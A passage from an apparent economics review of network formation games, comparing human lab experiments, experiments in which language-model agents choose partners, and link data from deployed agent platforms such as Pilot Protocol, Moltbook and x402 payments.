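The rule also reproduces the differences in efficiency, which Choi and colleagues didn't fit directly. But it is only one possible explanation, and there were only four groups of each kind. When Choi and colleagues simulated 100 players with the probabilities from the groups of fifty, efficiency fell further in the one-way game and stayed high in the two-way game.

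### Timing and information

Star-like networks formed among identical players in Valencia but not in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, although theory predicted much the same star in both. Timing is a likely reason. Players who choose simultaneously can all add or all drop the same link, as in the earlier two-agent example, whereas in continuous time the others can see the first change and adjust. Choi, Goyal and Moisan, in *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, also credit continuous choice for the close match with theory in three other games with up to 100 players. But the Valencia and Goeree experiments also differed in payoffs and group size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

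Continuous time brought a new problem in the two-way groups of fifty, where a few people opened many links early on to attract others, then gradually cut them. The most connected player lost about 60 points on average, although opening no links would have guaranteed a gain of 10.

Seeing what others earn may prevent this kind of contest. In Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019), *Network Formation in Large Groups*, players chose their links and how much costly effort to make, which benefited their partners. Players in large groups who saw only their own payoffs competed fiercely to become the hub, and the winners often earned less than the players around them. When players could see everyone's payoffs, challengers gave up sooner and the hub did well. This information made much less difference in small groups.

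In Horvath (2024), *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, players chose links and effort, and benefited only from their direct partners. The complete network was always the optimum, and it was the only equilibrium when links were cheap. Yet players formed only 60% to 80% of the possible links. They linked to whoever made the most effort and ignored others worth linking to. Telling them exactly what each link was worth didn't significantly change how many links they formed.

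In Horvath's experiment, a link benefited only the two players it connected, as also seems true of links between advertising agents. The players failed to form many links that would have been profitable, and earned about 65% of the equilibrium payoff in groups of five and 34% in comparable groups of nine.

### Settling, shape and cost

Small groups usually settled when the equilibrium treated everyone alike or one player was an obvious hub. In Carrillo and Gaduh, *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, groups of six players who needed each other's consent to link also tended to reach a pairwise stable network when one existed, and the one with high payoffs when there were several. When none existed, they tended not to settle, as the theory predicts. Large groups settled only loosely. In the two-way groups of fifty, overall measures such as the number of links levelled off, but nearly half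 the players could still have gained by changing their own links.

The theory predicted the general shape of the networks better than their exact shape. People in the two-way groups of fifty built networks with a dominant hub and short distances, but turning one into an exact star would have taken about 45 link changes on average. The one-way groups of fifty didn't come close to the predicted cycle, and they formed hubs that the theory doesn't predict.

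Changing the cost of a link should distinguish these games from preferential attachment, but the evidence is mixed. When Falk and Kosfeld raised the cost of a one-way link from 5 to 25, the share of choices with two or more links fell from 19% to almost zero, and the share with no links rose from almost zero to 25%. In Horvath's experiment, lowering the cost of links didn't significantly increase the number people formed.

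The price of anarchy was too loose a bound to test. In the one-way game with fifty players, everyone earns 400 in the cycle, which is the optimum, and 10 in the empty network, which is the worst equilibrium. The optimum's total payoff is therefore 40 times that of the worst equilibrium, but it was about 2.7 times what the real groups earned. In the two-way game, these ratios are 31 and 1.2. The price of anarchy was therefore almost no help in predicting in which game groups would fall further short of the optimum.

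### Why people may differ from AI agents

Software can check every possible link in a group of fifty many times a second, without fatigue or misclicks. If human error broke the large cycles, agents programmed to play best responses should do much better, as the simulated players did. But they would need a view of the whole network, which the owners of real agents usually can't get.

People also bring motives that a firm might not give its agent. In some of Caria and Fafchamps's sessions, a link only passed the player's own information to someone else, so a selfish player had no reason to prefer one partner to another. The farmers still formed networks as efficient as before. In other sessions, the farmers learned which players were in their own group, "mango" or "pineapple", and linked to those players more often, although the groups were assigned at random.

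Fifty people also differ from each other more than fifty copies of one language model do. In the grid-search experiment by He and colleagues, nearly every agent chose the same square first. This uniformity could help agents agree on a hub, if they all pick the same name on a list, but it could also make simultaneous moves clash more often. A language model doesn't necessarily calculate best responses, either. When language models choose partners, they too are drawn to the ones with many links.

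## Experiments in which language models choose partners

In most experiments on how language models choose partners, links have no cost. A model reads a list of candidates and has to pick some of them, usually without being told what a link is worth. Such experiments can show which candidates a model favours, but not whether it weighs the cost of a link against the benefit. Studies that give the agents payoffs are rarer and harder to interpret.

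### Choosing partners when links are free

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5-turbo play each newcomer to an online social network. The model saw how many friends each member had and the member's name, a random three-character string, and then picked a fixed number of members to befriend. A handful of members received almost all the links, making the network more unequal than real social networks.

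Popularity only partly explained why some members attracted far more links than others. Large differences remained when De Marzo and colleagues hid how many friends each member had, because the model preferred names with certain combinations of letters. Shuffling the names before each choice removed this effect.

| | Model saw numbers of friends | Model saw only names |
|---|---|---|
| Names stayed the same | A few members got almost all links | Some members got far more links than others, regardless of how long they had been there |
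| Names changed before each choice | A few hubs and many members with few links, as under preferential attachment | Roughly a random network |

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models could also be biased toward certain names. Real agents keep the same name from one decision to the next, so an agent might be a hub partly because a widely used model tends to choose its name.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from four later models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In the basic version, newcomers joined one at a time until the network had 1,500 members. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members, along with each member's number of connections, and had to choose exactly two, three or five members from the sample.

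All four models came close to always choosing the best-connected members in the sample, a stronger tendency than preferential attachment. Under preferential attachment, a member with six connections would be chosen over one with three two times out of three, whereas these models would nearly always choose the member with six. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that the models may have relied on connections because they had no other information. When the list also gave one personal attribute, such as political orientation, the models favoured members who shared it, and connections mattered less.

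In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) asked 203 people and five models to choose one of three profiles, either as a friend at college or as a contact at work. Each profile showed how similar the person was to the chooser, how many links they had and how many contacts the two shared. People and models ranked these three factors in the same order. Both preferred similar profiles at college and dissimilar ones at work. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, so a network whose agents all use one model may be more uniform than a network of people.

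The same researchers also took real networks, removed one of a person's links, and had a model choose a contact for that person from 5 or 15 candidates. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that in one college's friendship network GPT-4 put a weight of 1.95 on similarity and 0.41 on the candidate's number of links. In a company's network, three of the five models put more weight on the number of links than on similarity. Popularity therefore matters less when a model knows other things about the candidates, but how much less depends on the setting and the model.

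A preference for well-connected partners is consistent with network formation games, in which the hub is often the best choice. When a fifth firm joined the star in the earlier example, the game predicted that it would always link to the hub, while preferential attachment gave that link a probability of one half. Language models that nearly always pick the best-connected member are closer to the game's prediction. But they chose without being given any payoffs, so they might pick the hub even when it is a poor partner.

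These experiments also provide little evidence about consent. In one check, Papachristou and Yuan required the chosen agent to confirm the link, and it always did. Accepting carried no link cost, so a selfish agent had no reason to refuse. In the connections model with six agents and a link cost of 1, the hub of a star should refuse because it loses 0.2 on every link. Language models that accept every request would keep the star together at the expense of the hub's owner.

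Newer models differ from each other too. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) let agents interact freely in simulated worlds. Across ten repetitions, 32 of 37 measures of the agents' behaviour and networks were stable, but changing the model made a marked difference. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more lasting partners than agents running on Qwen3.5. A researcher therefore can't infer an owner's link costs from the number of links its agent has, since the choice of model may explain that number.

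### Choosing whom to listen to

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy built a testbed of 100 agents that have a reason to choose partners carefully, because each holds only one of the five pieces of text needed to answer a question. In one task, the questions are about details in old books. In the other, agents debate everyday topics, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent.

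There are two types of agent, which differ in their model or their assigned role. The network starts with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and grows over 100 steps:

1. An administrator program decides whether a new agent approaches existing ones, existing agents approach a new one, or existing agents approach each other.
2. To choose an existing agent, the program first picks a type, favouring the type that already has more communication. It then picks any agent of that type at random.
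3. The agent making the approach writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it.
4. The other agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it decides how many tokens, extra rounds and how much reasoning to allow.
5. The program rescales these amounts so that every step adds the same total to the network.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing the communication it sends by the communication it receives. Stronger models generally had more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 had more than GPT-4.1-mini, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

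An agent's role could matter more than the strength of its model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, "explainers" had more influence than "verifiers", and "proponents" had more than "opponents". The explainers and proponents generally kept their advantage even when they ran on a weaker Gemini model than the other agents. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect because the more capable agents stay out of central positions.

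Which agents become central affects the quality of the answers. Both false and true claims spread further when they started with central agents. Weakening the messages from the favoured role to the other role improved the answers when the favoured agents were less reliable, and made them worse when those agents were more reliable.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share of all communication converges. The share after each step is a running average:

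new share = old share + (share of the latest step − old share)/(t + 1),

where t is the number of earlier steps. If a type has half of all communication after 100 steps and gets all of it in the next, its share rises only to about 50.5%. The proof assumes that the expected result of the next step depends only on the current shares, and that the resulting average dynamics have exactly one stable resting point. Under these assumptions, random variation averages out and the shares approach that point with probability one.

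The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The paper gives a condition that guarantees this assumption, and the condition is easiest to interpret when the program samples senders and receivers in the same way and the average link weights are at most 1. In that case, it holds only if less than half of the sampling probability depends on existing communication, with the rest depending on the number of agents of each type. The proof therefore guarantees convergence when popularity has a fairly weak effect on who gets new opportunities, though the shares may still converge when the effect is stronger.

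In tests, a version of the model fitted to the agents' choices predicted the shares with a relative mean squared error of about 10% for the two GPT models and 13% for the two Gemini models. But the resting point isn't a Nash equilibrium, because agents never cut links and nobody checks whether an agent could do better with other partners.

The experiment's rules also produce part of the pattern. The program offers partners of the more prominent type more often, so a type with an early lead gets more opportunities to form links. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify this rule by the limited number of agents that a real agent can see. The models themselves prefer one type over the other. A receiving agent can't deliberately favour popular agents, because the published prompt includes the other agent's role, model, text and pitch, but not its number of links.

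The prompt also tells agents to favour whichever agent they consider more reliable, based on how persuasive and confident its pitch is. The prompt names the model behind each pitch, so agents could be choosing stronger models partly because they recognise the names.

No agent pays for a link, and the rescaled values don't show how much communication an agent allowed in total. If an agent accepts two offers and allows 0.2 and 0.1 units of communication, the program rescales these to 2/3 and 1/3. It rescales 0.8 and 0.4 to the same values. Two groups of agents could thus produce the same network even if one allowed four times as much communication and its owners' bills were four times as high.

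### Games with a stated price

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, studied games in which agents have explicit payoffs, and trained a model to play them better. In the link-and-effort game, agents first choose partners, and a link forms only if both sides want it. They then decide how much effort to make. An agent's payoff is

αx − x²/2 + s × x × (total effort of its partners) − c × (number of its links),

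where x is its own effort, α its productivity, s the strength of the gain from working together and c the price of a link. Horvath's experiments with people, in which players formed too few links, used a similar kind of game.

Zhang and colleagues divided the agents' total payoff in the final round by the best possible total. They tested seven large models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with three runs per setting.

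| Game | Agents | Price of links | Scores of the seven large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-and-effort | Different from each other | c per link | 0.001 to 0.033 |
| Link-and-effort | Alike | c per link | 5.4 to about 8 billion |
| Public goods | Alike | None | 0.445 to 0.877 |

A score above 1 should be impossible, but the second game has no best possible total. If n identical agents all link to each other and each makes effort x, working together adds s(n − 1)x² to each agent's payoff, while effort costs only x²/2. When s(n − 1) exceeds 1/2, which for six agents means s above 0.1, extra effort eventually raises the total without limit. The paper doesn't explain what number it used as the optimum in this case, or how it calculated the optimum for agents that differ from each other. So the scores for those differing agents don't establish that they lost 97% or more of what was possible.

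Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do better when the agents are similar, but they compare different agents in the link-and-effort game with similar agents in the public goods game. The games differ in much more than the agents. In the public goods game, agents form groups for free and contribute between 0 and 1 each. Each group's contributions are multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among its members, so the total payoff is (r − 1) times the total contribution, however the agents are grouped.

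This gives selfish agents an easy way to reach the optimum. In the paper's example, r is 1.5, so an agent that refuses all partners and contributes 1 gets back 1.5, a payoff of 0.5. If every agent does this, the total payoff is as high as it can be. In a group of two or more, an agent gets back at most 0.75 for each unit it contributes, so in a single round it earns more by contributing nothing. If the paper calculated the optimum from these payoffs, the models earned 12% to 56% less than they could have secured by staying alone. This loss would come from poor choices of partners or effort, not from a conflict between stability and efficiency.

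The paper separately scores how close agents' efforts are to their individual best, but the score doesn't help for this game because its formula is inconsistent with the stated payoff. When r is 1.5, the formula gives 1/3 as a lone agent's best contribution. Every extra unit is profitable under that payoff, so the agent should contribute 1.

It's also unclear whether the agents in the link-and-effort game knew that links reduced their payoff. One published prompt subtracts c from an agent's payoff for each unit of effort and nothing for links. Under that rule, an agent benefits only from its partners' effort, so a selfish agent should accept every link and make no effort. Another prompt, which Zhang and colleagues used to produce training data, matches the formula above. If the tested agents saw the first prompt, we can't use their choices to learn how they respond when links reduce their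 payoff.

In a later test, eight identical agents had α = 1, s = 0.05 and c = 0.2. Under the formula, two agents who link each gain only about 0.05 and lose 0.2. Without links, each agent could get 0.5 by making an effort of 1, for a total of 4. Groups running on Qwen3-235B ended up with a negative total, through unprofitable links, badly chosen effort or both. All these models have since been superseded, and three runs are too few to show how often such failures occur.

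*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies how agents with different strengths in mathematics, facts and logic form groups. It derives conditions for stable groups that depend partly on how consistent the models' preferences are. Players' preferences in this kind of game depend on who is in their group, so the results don't cover the choice of individual links that each have a cost.

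### Do language models play best responses?

To play a best response, an agent has to predict what others will do and then choose well given that prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested mainly the prediction. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided whether to join something that becomes more valuable as more agents join. An agent's payoff from joining was

its own value + β × (number who join) − price.

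The agents' own values ran from 0 to 49. With β = 0.25 and a price of 19.99, for example, exactly 40 agents should join. The least keen of them has a value of 10, so its payoff is 10 + 0.25 × 40 − 19.99 = 0.01. In equilibrium, all agents correctly expect 40 to join. Agents who pay the price get access to all participants at once, so they can't choose individual partners.

When the agents had no record of earlier rounds, their forecasts were typically off by 6.7 participants at β = 0.25 and 14.0 at β = 0.75. They expected too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high. The effect on their decisions could be much smaller. If every forecast were 6.7 too high at β = 0.25, joining would look better by only about 1.7, and about two of the fifty agents would decide differently. At β = 0.75, an error of 14 would change about ten agents' decisions.

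Seeing earlier rounds helped when the price had moved steadily in one direction. With the longest history, the typical error fell to between 2 and 3 participants at the lower β and to about 5 at the higher β. When the price swung back and forth and gradually settled, the error at the higher β was still 13.9 participants.

Agents with inaccurate forecasts can still reach equilibrium. Suppose the price stays fixed and each agent expects as many participants as in the last round. Each round of best responses then multiplies the error by β. At β = 0.25, an error of 6.7 falls below 0.5 in two rounds. At β = 0.75, an error of 14 takes eight rounds to fall to about 1.4. Liu and colleagues changed the price in every round of the repeated games, so their agents had no chance to converge this way. Their results show that GPT-5 agents didn't go straight to the equilibrium, but not whether such agents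 would reach it through repeated adjustment.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) studied repeated adjustment directly. They placed sixteen agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours met and each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

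The researchers compared two rules for predicting an agent's next letter. *Fictitious play* assumes that an agent forms a belief from what its partners recently chose and plays a best response to it. *Reinforcement learning* assumes that the agent prefers whatever has paid off best for itself. Suppose an agent remembers these three meetings:

| Agent's letter | Partner's letter | Points |
|---|---|---|
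| M | Y | −50 |
| P | P | 100 |
| P | J | −50 |

Fictitious play treats Y, P and J as equally good, because partners chose each once. Reinforcement learning favours P, which earned the agent 25 points on average. Over 432 runs, fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, and its advantage was largest when agents remembered only two meetings. Given 240 of the same situations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

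This is some evidence that models respond to what they expect others to do. However, the best response in this game is to copy the letter that partners use most, so an agent that only imitates its partners would look just as rational. The grid-search experiment by He and colleagues showed that language models copy a lot. A game that rewards agents for differing from their neighbours, as the conformist games reward rebels, would distinguish best responses from imitation.

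The agents usually reached a fairly stable pattern, but often with several letters in use. In the least successful condition, neighbours matched in 85% of late meetings, which gives each agent an average of about 78 out of a possible 100 points per meeting. Agents that connected otherwise separate parts of a network matched less often than others because their neighbours used different letters. If these agents could choose partners, they would have a reason to drop the connecting links, and the network might split.

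### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies changes the price of a link while keeping everything else the same. Most couldn't have, because they told agents how many links to form or fixed the total amount of communication.

The six-agent example from the connections model would make a good test, in the version where whoever opens a link pays its full price. Every group starts as a star in which the outer agents pay for the links. The agents then take turns to add, keep or cut any links they pay for, and may end up with none. If they play selfish best responses, the outcome depends on the price:

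| Price of opening a link | Predicted network | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Every pair links | 15 |
| 2 | The star stays as it is | 5 |
| 4 | Agents cut every link | 0 |

At a price of 0.1, a direct link to an agent two steps away is worthwhile because it adds 0.16. At a price of 4, an outer agent gains by cutting its link to the hub, because that link brings it only 3.36. Preferential attachment predicts no change with the price. Each agent has only 32 possible sets of links, so researchers can check every decision against the best response.

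A second game should make the most popular partner a bad choice. Suppose information flows only to the reader. Agent A reads D and E, B and C each read D, and D and E read nobody. A newcomer can read one agent. It gets only D's information if it picks D, which has the most readers, but gets information from A, D and E if it picks A, which has no readers. Many of the farmers in Maharashtra got this kind of choice wrong. Agents should see new random names at each decision and no information about each other's models, so that neither names nor models can influence their choice.

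Researchers would also need to check whether the agents are pursuing their own payoffs at all. They could use the version in which links need consent and each side pays 1, because there the star is best for the group but not for its hub. They could instruct the agents in half of the groups to maximise their own payoffs and those in the other half to maximise the group's total. Starting from a star, the selfish agents should end up with no links, and the agents working for the group should keep the star. If both kinds of group keep it, the models are too cooperative for the game to predict their links, even when their owners have asked them to be selfish. If each outer agent also paid the hub a fee of 0.5 for their link, the star should survive in the selfish groups too.

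Conflicting aims need a separate test, and the earlier example of one agent chasing another between two hubs would be enough. Agents that follow their instructions and play best responses will keep switching hubs, so if they settle, at least one of them has stopped serving its owner's aim.

The test should include several current models, separately and in mixed groups, with far more than three runs at each price. If all three runs ended in the predicted network, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 5% significance level. If all of thirty runs did, that lower bound would be about 90%.

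## Networks formed by deployed AI agents

Agents with different owners already connect outside the laboratory, and some of their links are public. Researchers have mapped replies on a social network, ratings, payments and permissions to exchange messages. These maps show who connected to whom, but not what a connection was worth to either side.

### Pilot Protocol, where both sides must agree

Pilot Protocol gives agents addresses where other agents can reach them over the internet. Agents are private by default, and two agents can exchange messages only after a handshake in which each accepts the other. The specification, *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026), calls this a "bilateral trust model". In the game's terms, each accepted handshake is a bilateral link. A central registry relays handshake requests, which protects the privacy of agents that haven't yet agreed to talk.

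Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, analysed a snapshot of the registry taken on 11 February 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The table leaves out 401 links from agents to themselves, though the figure of 39 may include one.

| Measure | Pilot | Same number of links placed at random | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 626 | 626 | 626 |
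| Links | 1,567 | 1,567 | 625 |
| Average links per agent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Most links of any agent | 39 | About 13 | 625 |
| Clustering | 0.373 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Agents in the giant component | 65.8% | About 99% | 100% |
| Agents with no links | 66 | About 4 | 0 |

In the network creation game, every equilibrium is connected, because a player who can't reach someone has infinite cost. Pilot's network was in 104 pieces, although it had 2.5 times as many links as needed to connect everyone. Another 103 links in the right places would have joined the pieces. In the original game, one player could buy those links. When links need consent, the game still predicts a connected network if each unreachable agent counts as a very large cost, because two agents from different pieces would both gain by linking.

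The connections model penalizes isolation less, but it also rules out this network if all agents are alike. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that a pairwise stable network of identical players has at most one group of linked players, whereas Pilot had 38 separate groups. Suppose A and B are linked in one group, and C and D in another. A's link to B must be worth its cost to A. C would gain even more by linking to B, because C would reach A as well as everyone A reaches through B. B would also gain from this link, since D already finds a link to C worth its cost. B and C would therefore link, joining the two groups.

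Both models assume that agents benefit from their partners' partners. A Pilot handshake only lets two agents reach each other, so it gives neither access to the other's partners unless agents choose to forward messages. If only direct partners matter and all agents are alike, either every pair should link or none should, but fewer than 1% of pairs had linked.

The snapshot therefore rules out a settled network of identical agents under any of these three models. The games themselves could still apply if the agents differed or the network was still growing. The agents listed skills ranging from data analysis to recipes, so they probably wanted different partners, and the network may not have settled yet.

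The high clustering is evidence against a star and against preferential attachment in its usual form, which leaves few of an agent's partners linked to each other. But the agents may not have chosen many of these links. Calin notices that agents often linked to others that had registered at about the same time, and suggests that the self-links may come from onboarding scripts that contact a list of peers. If a script linked every newcomer to the three agents that registered just before it, nearly all agents would have six links and a clustering of 0.6, without any of them having compared partners. This wouldn't explain the agent with 39 links or the 66 with none, but it could explain many of the others.

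Calin, who built the protocol and works for Vulture Labs, the company that runs the network, writes that nobody instructed the agents to form these links. However, an instruction file that Vulture Labs publishes for agents lists "establish trust with other agents" among the reasons to use Pilot. People also deployed a minority of the 626 agents by hand for testing or research, and the data don't show which ones.

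Pilot has since grown to roughly 250,000 agents, "most without their owners' knowledge", according to *Pilot Protocol Launches with $4.5M to Build the Internet for Agents*, a company announcement published by 01net. If that is right, most owners can't be judging whether each link is worth having. The links would depend on the agents' language models and default instructions, and could be stable even if the owners would object to them.

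### Replies on Moltbook

Moltbook is a site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents registered within about a week, but only about 90,700 were active over a three-week period.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, mapped replies between agents during Moltbook's first three and a half days. The network has 5,981 agents and 70,145 one-way links, each running from one agent to another whose post or comment it replied to. Reciprocity was 0.197, meaning that about 20% of links had a matching link in the opposite direction. Degree assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links that two connected agents have, was −0.210, so agents with many links tended to be connected to agents with few. A star network has an assortativity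 of −1.

More than 97% of these agents were in the giant component, but this is weak support for the network creation game because the map leaves out agents that never posted or commented. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) also compared a larger reply network, with 17,417 agents and 161,320 links, with shuffled versions in which each agent kept its number of links but got random partners. The giant component was about as large after shuffling. So the network was connected because of how many replies agents sent and received, and their choice of partners made little difference. The negative assortativity was stronger than in the shuffled versions, so the numbers of links alone don't explain it.

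The one-way flow model has a stricter test. If a reply counts as reading someone, then in any equilibrium with links, every agent should be able to reach every other by following links in their direction. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, sampled 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments after Meta's purchase. Their figures imply a network of about 380 agents that split into 366 groups, with agents in the same group only if they could reach each other, so hardly any two agents could. A small sample of posts misses many links, so the full network would probably be somewhat better connected.

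The bigger problem is that a reply isn't the kind of link these games describe. In the game, a link has an ongoing cost, and the player maintaining it can cut it when it is no longer worth that cost. A reply uses tokens once and can't be maintained or cut afterwards, so a cumulative map of replies can only gain links. The map also omits agents that read a post without commenting, although in the one-way flow model the benefit comes from reading. Following an account is closer to a lasting link, but Holtz could obtain only each agent's follower count, not who the followers were.

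It isn't clear that replies brought much benefit either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, checked whether agents' later posts became more similar to posts they had commented on. On average they didn't, and the results looked much the same when the comparison used random posts from the same day instead. An agent could still have benefited in ways that didn't affect its later posts.

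Small changes in the definition of a link also affect the results. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered Moltbook's first 12 days and found a reciprocity of about 1%, compared with Holtz's 20%. It counted only comments made directly on posts. If A comments on B's post and B replies underneath, it records only a link from A to B, while Holtz records links in both directions. The two studies also covered different periods, which may have contributed to the gap.

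### People behind the accounts

Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a "hybrid human–AI system", because people set the agents' prompts and goals. This human involvement fits the games, since a player is a designer together with its agent, but testing them is difficult because the data don't include the agents' goals. An owner may have told an agent to look for useful information, advertise something or comment on everything it sees, and the same reply has a different payoff under each goal.

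Some accounts may not have been agents. Price and colleagues point out that the site had little or no way to verify whether a person or an agent ran an account. One person could also run many accounts, which would then count as a single player. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact copies of others and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages. Two of these templates promoted the same cryptocurrency. A link formed by pasting an advertisement is weak evidence of how an agent chooses partners.

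### Hubs that don't last

Hou and Ji, Price and colleagues, and Ting and colleagues all find hubs. In the network that Price and colleagues mapped, one account received comments from 423 others, and another commented on posts by 3,473. None of the 20 accounts that ranked highest for attracting comments was among the 20 that ranked highest for making them.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, find that no account stayed dominant. They built a separate network for each day and ranked accounts by PageRank, which scores an account highly when other high-scoring accounts comment on it. Only a handful of accounts stood out on any day, and they changed daily. The top accounts' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low.

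The two findings are compatible because an account can be a hub compared with the average without dominating the network. The highest PageRank score in the data of Price and colleagues was 0.0057, out of a total of 1 for all accounts. That is about 80 times the average for the network's 14,067 accounts, but the hub of a large star would score about 0.46. Combining several days of data also makes hubs look more permanent. If ten accounts are each popular for one day, the combined map shows ten hubs but doesn't show how briefly each was popular.

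A star equilibrium requires a lasting hub. Preferential attachment in its usual form also gives early hubs a lasting advantage, and Price and colleagues found that early accounts did better. The first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes (median 21), and the last quarter received an average of 1.9 (median 1). Price and colleagues don't treat this as proof of preferential attachment, because early accounts also had more days to collect upvotes, faced less competition, and may have had more skilled operators or promotion from the site.

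On Moltbook, attention may depend more on how recent a post is than on who wrote it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Popularity was very unequal, and activity declined over time in a pattern consistent with limited attention. If agents mostly comment on new posts, the most popular accounts will change even if no agent reconsiders its partners.

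The agents also seemed not to know who was popular. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for recommendations, such as the most influential accounts or the best posts, and only one post received valid ones. In controlled tests, language models strongly favoured well-connected partners, but the researchers showed them how many links each candidate had.

### Ratings and payments

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. One registry lists agents, and another stores ratings of them. Anyone other than an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, even without having used it, so a map of who rated whom may not show who deals with whom.

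Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that declared at least one service. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, submitting one typically cost about a quarter of a cent. About 91% of raters there showed signs of coordination, such as getting their first funds from the same source, so a hub in this network could easily be the work of one operator running a script.

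*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 3 August the registries had 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains. More ratings won't show which agents deal with each other until the ratings include proof of a transaction.

Payments are closer to what the games describe, because they have a price and a buyer can stop making them. With the x402 payment protocol, an agent pays for each use of a web service, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, collected about 137 million of these payments on Base over 280 days ending in June 2026. The network has 536,690 addresses and 718,668 links, and 76% of the addresses are in the giant component. Money rarely flowed in both directions. Most payments formed stars, each with many payers around one recipient, and the 20 largest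 stars accounted for 93% of payments.

Stars are the most common prediction in the theory, but these are poor evidence for it. In about 85% of payments, the payer and the recipient were the same address or belonged to the same group of linked addresses, usually with a common source of funds. In one case, a funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder. Nobody in this star had to persuade a separate owner to connect. (Ling and colleagues don't claim that all such payments are fake, since a company may hold wallets on behalf of many customers.)

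Grouping addresses by operator reduces the number of players. It takes 112 wallets to account for more than half of all payments, but only three operators. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. A snapshot from the day before would have shown a busy and apparently stable network.

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days in mid-2026, with an average value of about 5.5 cents. They report 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. These are counts of addresses, so there may be far fewer independent owners.

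### What a snapshot can test

The four sources can test different things.

| Data | What a link records | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Protocol | Permission for two agents to exchange messages | Whether the network is connected and has a predicted shape |
| Moltbook | One agent's reply to another | Whether attention stays with the same accounts |
| ERC-8004 | A rating of an agent | Nothing about partners, unless the rating includes proof of a transaction |
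| x402 | A payment from one address to another | Whether buyers leave when a price rises, once researchers have grouped addresses by owner |

None of them can show whether a network is in equilibrium, because that depends on payoffs. Suppose each Pilot agent gets a payoff of 1 from each of its current partners and nothing from anyone else, and each side pays 0.5 for a link. No agent would gain by adding or dropping a link, so the network would be in equilibrium, and its total payoff would be the highest possible. Now suppose each agent would get 1 from any direct partner, at the same link cost. All 195,625 pairs would then gain by linking, and the best total payoff would be about 125 times what the existing 1,567 links produce.

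Even if the agents' payoffs were known, observing one network wouldn't be enough to determine the price of anarchy, which measures the inefficiency of the worst equilibrium. If the observed network were an equilibrium, its inefficiency would only be a lower bound on the price of anarchy.

Repeated snapshots would help to show whether a network settles, provided that researchers compare individual links. Two snapshots of Pilot could each contain 1,567 links and have none in common. Unchanged links aren't enough either, since owners may have forgotten about them. To test for equilibrium and measure losses, researchers would need a record of

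- which agents have the same owner, and what goals and default partners that owner gave them
- when each link opened and closed, and which requests the other side refused
- which possible partners an agent knew about when it made its choice
- how much traffic each link carried, and whether agents forwarded messages for others
- what each side paid for the link, including the cost of processing messages
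- what each owner gained from the link, and how that gain depended on everyone else's links.

Some of this would be easy to collect. Pilot's registry already relays handshake requests, so its operator could record their times without reading any messages, and Calin proposes something similar for accepted links. Owners' gains are much harder to observe. Researchers could vary the price of links at random and see which ones owners keep. An owner who keeps a link at a price of 2 and drops it at 3 values it at between 2 and 3, at least while the rest of the network stays the same.
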